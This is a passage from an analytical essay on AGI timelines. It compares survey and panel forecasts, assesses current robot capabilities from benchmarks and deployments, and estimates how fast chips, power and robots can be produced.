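Wording alone can produce large gaps between forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave the chance of success within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's forecasts reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, and the published date of 2047 gives them equal weight.

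Adamczewski therefore suggests merging the answers about tasks and occupations, and is moderately confident that this is an improvement. The merged forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a fairer summary of what the researchers believed than either 2047 or 2116, but it cannot show how much of the delay they attributed to physical work.

### What researchers expected of particular tasks

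The same survey asked about 39 narrower tasks, and these answers are more informative about robots. Here the milestone was feasibility for one of the best-resourced laboratories, which could do the task within a year if it chose to. Each task received around 250 estimates. The researchers expected most of them, including folding laundry, to be feasible within ten years. They expected six to take longer:

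| Task | Years from 2023 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a good machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 27 |

Wiring a house is the only physical task among these. In 2023, AI researchers expected AI to do it in about 2040, five years before it could prove publishable theorems and ten years before it could solve a famous open problem. AI has since done both mathematical tasks, but electricians still have to wire houses, so the researchers had the order of mental and manual work partly backwards.

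This also weakens the 2047 date as evidence about robots. People who expected mathematics to take until 2050 had little reason to think manual work would come last. Someone with the same view of wiring and today's view of mathematics might give a similar date for machines doing every task, but for a different reason.

The broad forecasts were also much less stable than the narrow ones. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for the 32 tasks in both moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. The date when machines could do every task moved earlier by 13 years, and the date for every occupation moved earlier by 48. Researchers evidently did not base their broad forecasts on their forecasts for particular abilities.

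As a simple sensitivity test, the survey also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if only half as much of one of five inputs had been available. Robots were not among the inputs. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. Cotra's model had likewise underrated algorithms. However, the averages were fairly close together, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question.

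Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and the ones who did expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A fully representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. Grace defends the survey against several criticisms in *FAQ* but advises readers to treat its dates as rough estimates.

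AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the result of a newer wave, held in December 2024, as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". However, the median date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem moved later, from the 2050 implied by the 2023 survey to about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Even this newer wave predates nearly all the progress of the past two years.

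### A panel that leaves out physical work

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the survey round from April and May 2026.

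In this wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost up to five times as much as a person. The panellists forecast whether, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

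These dates assume success before 2100, so they are earlier than those in the unconditional forecast. Multiplying their probabilities by the 80% chance of success before 2100 gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2058. This calculation is only approximate because it combines medians from two separate answers, but it shows that the 2050 figure is not directly comparable with an unconditional median.

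| Forecast | When people answered | Physical work in the definition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question | By October 2026 | None | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | By October 2026 | One robot task | November 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | None | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | None | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, every task | Autumn 2023 | All | 2047 |
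| AI researchers, every occupation | Autumn 2023 | All | 2116 |

The table shows no consistent relation between requiring physical work and the forecast date. The LEAP experts' median is about 20 years later than the median for the stronger Metaculus question, even though the system they were asked about needs no robot.

Part of the reason is the word "every". A system that surpasses professionals in all but one desk job would still fall short, so the date depends on the occupation that is hardest to automate, just as it depends on the slowest stage when AGI requires several. Metaculus requires a system to pass only a handful of tests. The LEAP system also has to be on sale, and most of the panel has to accept that it qualifies, which could take years if the experts disagree.

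Definitions can't explain all of the difference. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. LEAP's experts gave only about a 20% chance that a similar target, which also leaves out robots, would be met by 2039. Some of the gap is due to timing, since they answered months before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. But the disagreement about software is larger than most estimates of how much longer robots would take.

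A survey could best measure the effect of physical work on forecasts by asking the same people at the same time about two definitions that differ only in a robot requirement. It could also randomly assign the definitions, as Grace and colleagues did with tasks and occupations. Without such a comparison, the difference in years between two published medians has no clear meaning.

### Forecasts about robots alone

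Asking only about robots avoids the problem. LEAP has devoted a survey wave to robotics, and Epoch AI and Metaculus put robotics questions to forecasters in 2026. A forecaster can combine the answer with a separate date for software, using whichever rule fits the order of the stages. The robotics question has to match the definition of AGI being forecast, because Metaculus's definition requires only one robot while others require millions.

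Robot makers' own estimates for a breakthrough include the end of 2027, three to five years and two to ten years. These companies have a reason to name early dates because they need investors and customers, but they also know about results they have not yet made public. The term "breakthrough" is also vague. A company might use it for a robot that tidies an unfamiliar kitchen once, slowly, but that would be little progress toward meeting a forecast that requires affordable robots in most workplaces.

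The researcher survey's 2040 estimate for house wiring concerns a specific task, and most respondents were not selling robots. But few of them were likely to know much about electrical work, and the dates they predicted for mathematics were far too late. The estimate is useful mainly as a record of what AI researchers believed in 2023.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. When they predicted something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

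Todd had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and includes those forecasts in the comparison:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most panellists: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
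| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks. Progress on task length outpaced the panel's forecast almost immediately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

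The largest error was in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, about 28 years before the median date in the 2024 survey of researchers. Todd had given such a problem a 7% chance of being solved by December 2027. The error came partly from assuming that solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, was much easier than having new ideas. Todd had also been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one.

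Forecasts of how quickly AI would change work and the economy have so far been more accurate than forecasts of what it could do. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The difference between the two kinds of forecast matters for any definition of AGI that requires wide use.

It is harder to tell whether forecasts about robots have erred in the same direction. The clearest record is for self-driving cars, where most of the predictions that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected were too early. In his 2015 pledge about his son's driving licence, Chris Urmson allowed about five years for the technology, which has already taken more than twice as long.

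In the known forecasting errors, software arrived sooner than people expected and machines that act in the physical world arrived later. But these errors come from different decades and different kinds of forecaster. Many of the predictions about self-driving cars came from people who were building them. AI company leaders have been too optimistic about software as well, so insiders' errors about software and cars may differ only in degree. Forecasters without a product to sell have clearly underestimated software progress, but most of their predictions about robots, such as house wiring by 2040, are not yet due.

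A forecaster should therefore be willing to move survey dates for mental work earlier, but should not automatically do the same for dates that depend on robots. Suppose AGI requires both software and robots, the two develop in parallel, and a forecaster expects software in 2045 and robots in 2040. Learning that software will arrive 15 years sooner, in 2030, moves the AGI forecast only five years earlier, to 2040, because robots would then arrive last. If the software also speeds up work on robots, the forecast will move by more than five years.

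## What robots can do now, in tests and at work

Most published forecasts about robots are old or come from companies that sell robots, so estimating a date for the robot stage also requires looking at what robots can do now. Some already do paid work, but in tests the best systems still fail most of the hard object-handling tasks. Their scores rose sharply in autumn 2026, though mainly in simulation and with models too slow for most physical work.

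### From camera images to movement

A robot foundation model is a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to control robots. Many are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the idea to 2023, when Google researchers took a language model that could interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, could move a banana to a chosen spot on a table. It output a short series of numbers giving the position and rotation of the robot's gripper.

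Other software then calculates which joint angles will bring the gripper to that position, and the motor drives turn the joints. The cameras take new pictures, the model produces the next set of numbers, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Because the new pictures show the result of each movement, the model can correct a miss.

Developers disagree about the best material for pretraining. Rivière and Denain describe models that start from language and images, from generated video, from simulations of many robot bodies, and from recordings of real robots. All of these developers assume that broad pretraining produces better robots than training from scratch for each task.

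### What has to run on the robot

A walking robot may fall over if it pauses for as long as a chatbot can before answering. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The general-purpose models tested could produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. An arm bolted to a table can wait longer between commands, provided that nothing around it is moving.

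Larger models make the problem worse. The biggest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. A chip generally has to read all of a model's parameters from memory for each output. At one byte per parameter, producing 50 outputs a second would mean reading 2,750 gigabytes a second for a model of that size, compared with 250 for one with five billion parameters. Reading 2,750 gigabytes a second requires data-centre hardware, which would be hard to power and cool inside a mobile robot.

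Batteries already limit how long robots can run. According to Rivière and Denain, the best four-legged robots run for at most two hours. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. Any power used for computing shortens those times.

Developers can divide the work between two models. In Helix, a system from the humanoid maker Figure, a large, slow model interprets the scene and a smaller one updates the robot's movements 200 times a second. The large model could also run in a data centre, although Williams notes that the robot would probably still need a small model on board in case the connection failed. The limit on model size therefore applies mainly to the model that has to react quickly.

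Hands and touch sensors also wear out, so some developers rely on cameras instead of touch. Physical Intelligence's robots can turn a key and spread peanut butter without any force sensing. The designer of a set of robot challenges that included both tasks said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do by vision alone. But a camera cannot help much when the hand hides the object. *平均成功率91%！苹果研究团队披露机器人“大脑”进展* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, reports that Apple's researchers found this with HALO, their control system for humanoids, and suggest adding touch.

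### Fourteen tasks, from the laboratory to paid work

In their February 2026 assessment for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain rated robots on 14 tasks. They chose tasks that mattered economically, used skills that might carry over to other work and had enough evidence for a rating. For each task they reviewed the best robot of any shape, looking at its reliability, speed, cost and how well its skills transfer. They counted only robots that act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because they follow scripts. The ratings are judgements based on published results, company videos and interviews. They ran no new trials.

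| Category | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills work, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the task works fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
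| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Warehouse picking, underwater inspection |

Warehouse robots are the most advanced at handling objects. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than people. Roboticists put the reliability of such systems above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. Their surroundings make the work easier, and people still assist them. Vulcan works in an area without people and signals for help with items it cannot handle, while an employee has to bring Stretch to each container.

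The rating for cable work depends on how much of the job is included. One laboratory robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. But no robot had attempted the full task of wiring the inside of a cramped PC case, so Rivière and Denain placed that task two categories below pilot use. Furniture assembly ranked lower still. The best robot could position one type of plank, and a person had to drive in the screws.

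Robots' success with laundry depends on the item. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, which took the robot at least ten times as long as a person. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success and no human help, at about 60% of human speed.

The last few percentage points of a robot's success rate make a large difference to the cost of supervision. At 40 shirts an hour, a robot with a 95% success rate would leave two failures an hour for somebody to fix. At 99.9%, it would leave one every 25 hours.

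### Why transfer matters more than speed

Transfer is a robot's ability to handle objects, places or tasks that its training did not cover. Rivière and Denain consider the lack of transfer the main obstacle to wider use of robots.

Owners can often make up for a robot's low speed by running it for longer or adding more robots. A robot that works 20 hours a day at 40% of human speed does as much as a person does in eight hours, and so do two robots that each work 20 hours at 20%. A household robot can also work while everybody is out. Adding robots does not make up for poor transfer of skills to new settings, because if one robot cannot open an unfamiliar cupboard, others with the same training cannot either.

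Retraining is worthwhile only for work that repeats. For most of the challenges that included the key and the peanut butter, Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of new data per task, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average. Nine hours is little time to spend on a movement that a warehouse robot will make a million times, but a lot for a plumber's robot that works on a different sink on every visit. A definition of AGI that covers nearly all physical work includes many jobs like the plumber's.

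Delivery robots and underwater vehicles reached customers first partly because moving around requires less precision than handling objects. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without harm, but a robot hand that far off would miss the glass it was reaching for.

Some robots can transfer their skills to new settings. Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and it could tidy bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though it often needed more than one attempt. It did nearly as well as a model trained in those same homes. Harder kinds of transfer remained untested, such as coping with dried-on food, a nearly full dishwasher or the controls of an unfamiliar appliance.

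Results from November 2026 are better, but performance still drops when a robot has to do several tasks in a row. Apple's HALO learned its movements in simulation and then controlled a real Unitree G1 humanoid in six places that nobody had scanned beforehand. It succeeded in 91% of 360 trials of single tasks. On sequences of tasks, its success rate averaged 70%, and it fell to 50% for the sequence of ducking past an obstacle, walking to a target and pushing a box. If each step independently had a 91% chance of success, a three-step sequence would succeed 75% of the time, so most of the average drop could come from having more chances to fail.

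Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 50,000 hours of first-person video, then trained further on robot data. In simulation, it succeeded 92% of the time in scenes like those used for the robot training, but 69% when the scenes varied at random.

### How much pretraining and more data help

The most careful test of pretraining is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, by the Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025). The team pretrained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations from public data and more than 500 of its own tasks. It then adapted a pretrained model to each test task and compared it with a model trained on that task alone. The 1,800 real-world trials were blind, to keep the evaluators' expectations from affecting the results.

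Pretraining helped most when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks already in the pretraining data, the adapted model was clearly better than the single-task models on three under normal conditions and on ten when the team altered the scene. It also needed fewer demonstrations to learn new tasks. Without extra training on each task, however, the pretrained model was no better overall than the single-task models, and it was worse in some real-world tests. The team later found an error in how it had processed the pretraining data, which may have worsened that model's results.

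Performance also rose predictably with the amount and variety of pretraining data, and companies can buy more of both. At 2,000 working hours a year, 50,000 hours of video is only 25 years of one person's work. Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reported a month into the programme that Figure's robots had become six times as successful at chores.

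To turn such gains into a date, a forecaster needs to know how quickly failures fall as data grows. Suppose a model trained on 50,000 hours of data fails 31% of the time in unfamiliar scenes, and customers will accept 1%. If every tenfold increase in data cut failures tenfold, the model would need about 1.5 million hours, which a rich company could collect. If each tenfold increase only halved failures, the model would need about five billion hours, or 2.5 million person-years of full-time filming. Toyota's results, from 1,700 hours, don't show which rate would apply so far beyond the data.

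### General-purpose models at the controls

Developers might not need a specialised robot model if a general one could control robots. Berman and colleagues tested 12 language models on several robot bodies with several methods of control, from setting the force of each motor to giving high-level commands to a pretrained robot model. For balancing and walking, they paused the simulation while the language model computed its next command.

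The models mostly failed at direct control. Each model made 200 attempts across 40 kitchen tasks with a simulated robot arm, and between 0% and 5.5% of those attempts succeeded. None of the models got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, even with the pauses.

Models did far better when they supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, and could accept, edit or replace each movement it proposed. But they all did worse than MolmoAct working alone, because they overrode good proposals. Supervision helped on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model on these tasks, succeeded in a substantial share of its attempts, although each model made only 36 attempts.

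Mythos Preview's success rate under direct control also rose from 6% to 32% on ten tasks when the researchers gave it a cursor that it could move over the camera image to read off objects and distances. A low score can therefore reflect a poor connection between model and robot, which engineers might fix quickly.

General models are already good at programming robots. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of staff without robotics expertise tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, and the team with access to Claude took about half as long. In *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 repeated the work almost unaided. It took under ten minutes on average to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the faster team. It still could not control the dog precisely enough to bring back the ball.

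OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was much better than earlier models at controlling robots directly. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the simulated part of a benchmark introduced two months earlier in *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Without any robot training for the test, Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, more than any of 40 specialised models. The older GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 0.9%.

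The average conceals opposite strengths. DM0.5 was the best of the specialised models:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31% | 2% |
| Varied scenes and objects | 31% | 11% |
| Remembering earlier events | 39% | 47% |
| Long sequences | 8% | 20% |
| Precision | 4% | 17% |
| Average | 22% | 19% |

Astra was better than the specialised model at working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, but worse at precise movement. Astra had the advantage of a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the specialised models did not get. It paused for seconds between movements, and in tests on real robots its unsafe actions damaged equipment. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student, told Williams that the model had shocked roboticists but was "not very useful" yet.

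The simulated benchmark RoboColiseum shows a similar split. According to 华尔街见闻's October article *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and judging space, but all four lost to a specialised model at complex movements such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When the instructions mentioned the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

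By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra could control a simulated humanoid robot well enough to succeed in 61 of 100 attempts at household and industrial tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten such tasks with a simulated G1. For each task, a model had five practice attempts, kept only its own notes and code from them, and then faced ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into a washing machine.

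The most recent test, Robots' Last Exam, opened to the public on 28 November. Its ten scenes are set in real workplaces and come from jobs such as making milk tea and coffee. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on physical manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). This suggests that success in simulation is a poor guide to readiness for paid work. The tasks differ from those in the simulations, though, so the gap in scores does not measure how much harder the real world is.

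### Demonstrations, trials and commercial use

A demonstration shows that a robot has done something at least once. The company chooses which attempt to publish, and it may speed up the video or have staff reset the scene between attempts. A person may be controlling the robot, as appeared to be the case when the firm 1X showed its humanoid watering plants. Figure's uncut, hour-long video of package sorting is stronger evidence because viewers can see the robot's mistakes and how it recovers, although it shows only one setting.

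Trials measure how often a robot succeeds under stated conditions, but a small number of trials gives only a rough estimate. If a robot succeeds in 25 of 50 real-world trials, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Researchers can run thousands of trials in simulation, but Chen and colleagues caution that simulation cannot fully reproduce physical contact, motor errors and noisy camera images.

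The choice of tasks also affects the result. Toyota's team aimed for tasks that its robots would complete about half the time, because that makes differences between models easiest to see. Its absolute success rates are therefore a poor measure of how close robots are to being useful. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index found that robots failed about 88% of household tasks. Physical Intelligence's 95% success rate at folding T-shirts is consistent with that figure, because this is one of the easier chores.

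Commercial use is the best evidence that a robot is reliable and cheap enough for a particular job, and it reveals wear that a short trial would miss. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and the clients accepted 99% of them. But customers buy robots for the jobs that robots are best suited to, and people may still be helping the robots. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for over six months, with remote operators handling many of the unusual cases. Robots can also do a job before businesses start using them for it, so commercial use is weak evidence of what a robot will first be able to do next year.

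### Why no agreed trend line gives a date

Forecasters can extrapolate the length of coding tasks that AI completes because METR measures many models consistently. Robotics has no equally accepted measure. The blog post *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that researchers cannot score a robot against a fixed set of recorded answers, because each small error changes what the robot faces next. Joints, sensors and motors can also affect the result more than the algorithm, so two teams with the same model may get different scores.

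Rankings also vary by leaderboard. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* compared three and found that no model led all of them. Some teams had also been gaming one of the three, RoboArena, by volunteering to evaluate models and then leaving some of their assigned comparisons unfinished.

The boldest attempt at a trend line is Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines many benchmarks into one index. It measures progress by the odds that the best current model outscores π0, the leading model of October 2024, on the same benchmark. By November 2026 those odds had reached about 100 to 1. How fast they are growing depends on the period:

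| Period | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|
| August 2025 to August 2026 | About 9.5 months |
| The two-year trend | About 5 months |
| Since September 2026 | About 5 weeks |

Most of the recent jump came from two general-purpose models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were released eight days apart. Specialised robot models stayed on the slower two-year trend. Playground suggests AI companies have begun training their general models for robot use, since the newest ones control robots much better than their coding scores would predict. If so, the jump could be a one-off gain from adding training that earlier models lacked, or the start of a period in which the richest AI companies put serious effort into robots. Three months of data is too little to tell which.

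The odds of outscoring an old model also don't measure how often a model completes a job. On the hardest tasks that Playground tracks with real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten. Playground projects that it would finish nine in ten within a year at the recent pace, but only about a quarter at the two-year pace. Even nine in ten would be far below the 99% or more that warehouses get from their robots.

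Cost gives a firmer basis for a calculation. Each completed task now takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, including the failed attempts:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

An attempt therefore costs about $11.50 and lasts about three minutes. With a 90% success rate, a completed task would cost about $13, close to Playground's projection of $12. But an hour of robot operation would cost about $230, roughly nine times the $25 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for an hour of human-equivalent work. If running costs fell tenfold every two years, the pace that 80,000 Hours estimates for algorithmic progress in general, computing would cost less than $25 an hour in about two years. Almost none of the $25 would be left for the robot's body, and the robot would also have to work as fast as a person.

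## How fast chips, power plants and robots can be built

If a forecast requires AI to do a large share of the world's work, it has to include the time needed to build enough chips and robots. AI chips are already in mass production, and their output more than doubles each year. Humanoid robots start from a far smaller base of about 16,000 in 2025. If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, their output would probably reach 40 million a year, the number required in the 2023 estimate, between 2031 and 2035.

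### Chips compared with the 2023 estimate

Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* measures the supply of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the chips' combined peak speed divided by that of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. According to the database, quarterly sales of computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have since grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the previous quarter's total.

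Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 300,000 to 30 million wafers for a tenth of the world's work came with a power requirement of 30 to 3,000 gigawatts. Both figures assume chips a hundred times as fast and as energy-efficient as the H100. With H100s, everything would be about a hundred times larger:

| | Needed with H100s | Needed with chips 100× better | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 billion to 200 billion | 20 million to 2 billion | About 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 |
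| Wafers | 30 million to 3 billion | 300,000 to 30 million | About 400,000 used for AI chips in 2025 |
| Power | 3,000 to 300,000 GW | 30 to 3,000 GW | Over 20 GW for the chips sold by early 2026 |

The wafer and power figures overstate how close supply is to the target, because today's chips are nowhere near a hundred times better than an H100. A fairer measure is the number of H100-equivalents sold, which reached 20 million by the end of 2025, or 1% of the lower requirement. If that total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach the lower requirement at the end of 2030 and the upper one, which is a hundred times larger, at the end of 2035. Doing all of the world's paid work would take ten times as much computing, which would add two and a half years to either date.

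Better software can get more work out of the same chips. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold growth per year, capacity would increase a hundredfold in three years. However, Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a new AI workforce would have to compete with existing users for chips.

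### Wafers, packaging and memory

The number of wafers used for AI chips has grown faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. They gave a 90% chance that AI chipmaking could reach 200,000 wafers a year by the late 2030s, and a 50% chance that it could reach 2 million. Chipmakers produced 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for 2025 chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of them. That is roughly 400,000 wafers, already twice the 200,000 level.

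Part of this growth came from taking a larger share of existing factories' output, which cannot continue for long. In early 2023 Nvidia used perhaps 0.5% of the most advanced wafers, so it could in theory have grown a hundredfold or more by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. AI chip designers now use 12% of these wafers, which leaves room for about an eightfold increase. To grow further, they need new chip factories, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected to take three to five years each to build.

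Besides wafers, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. The same four designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of both. Packaging, rather than wafers, was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and memory then replaced it.

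Packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates the business, has roughly doubled each year. It rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. The research firm TrendForce expects 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, according to techsoda in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. In *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, Chen (2026) reports market rumours of further growth, although new packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Packaging and the most advanced wafers were both still in short supply in September, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*.

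The memory shortage may last longer. All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the bottleneck to continue through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. Memory makers can switch factories from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, but an analyst told Tom's Hardware that each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three or four times as many wafers. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

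The 2.5-fold annual growth happened despite these shortages, so the shortages alone are no reason to expect a slowdown. But every part of the supply chain has to keep expanding for the trend to last. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers, to become the bottleneck between 2028 and 2030, according to interview notes by 2ooks in *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*. ASML makes about 70 of the most advanced type a year and may reach only 100 a year by 2030. If the doubling time for computing power lengthened from nine months to 18, the hundredfold increase would take ten years instead of five.

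### Power

Electricity could delay meeting the lower requirement until after 2030, even if chip output stays on trend. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and estimated that the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts. A data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, or about 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, two billion H100-equivalents would need about 2,700 gigawatts, more than five times what the United States generates. Chips ten times as efficient would reduce this to 270 gigawatts, still more than ten times what data centres would need to run the January 2026 stock.

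OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later, and tripled again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Growth at that rate gets harder once it requires new power plants. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave typical construction times, including planning and approval, of two years for renewable plants, four for plants that burn fuel and about ten for nuclear plants. They also noted that a company training one very large model might need 10 to 100 gigawatts in a single region, which would be much harder to supply than the same amount spread around the world.

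The timing of investment matters as much as construction speed. If developers already sell enough AI to pay for new power plants, they may order them before AGI arrives, and construction then overlaps with work on the algorithms. Waiting for a working system would put the full construction time after that work. The current boom in chip sales suggests that much of the construction will overlap with work on the algorithms.

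### How many robots factories make, and who buys them

Robot makers have less to build on. In April 2026 the two Epoch AI researchers who had earlier rated robots on 14 tasks published a study of production. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated output for five types of robot:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
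| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

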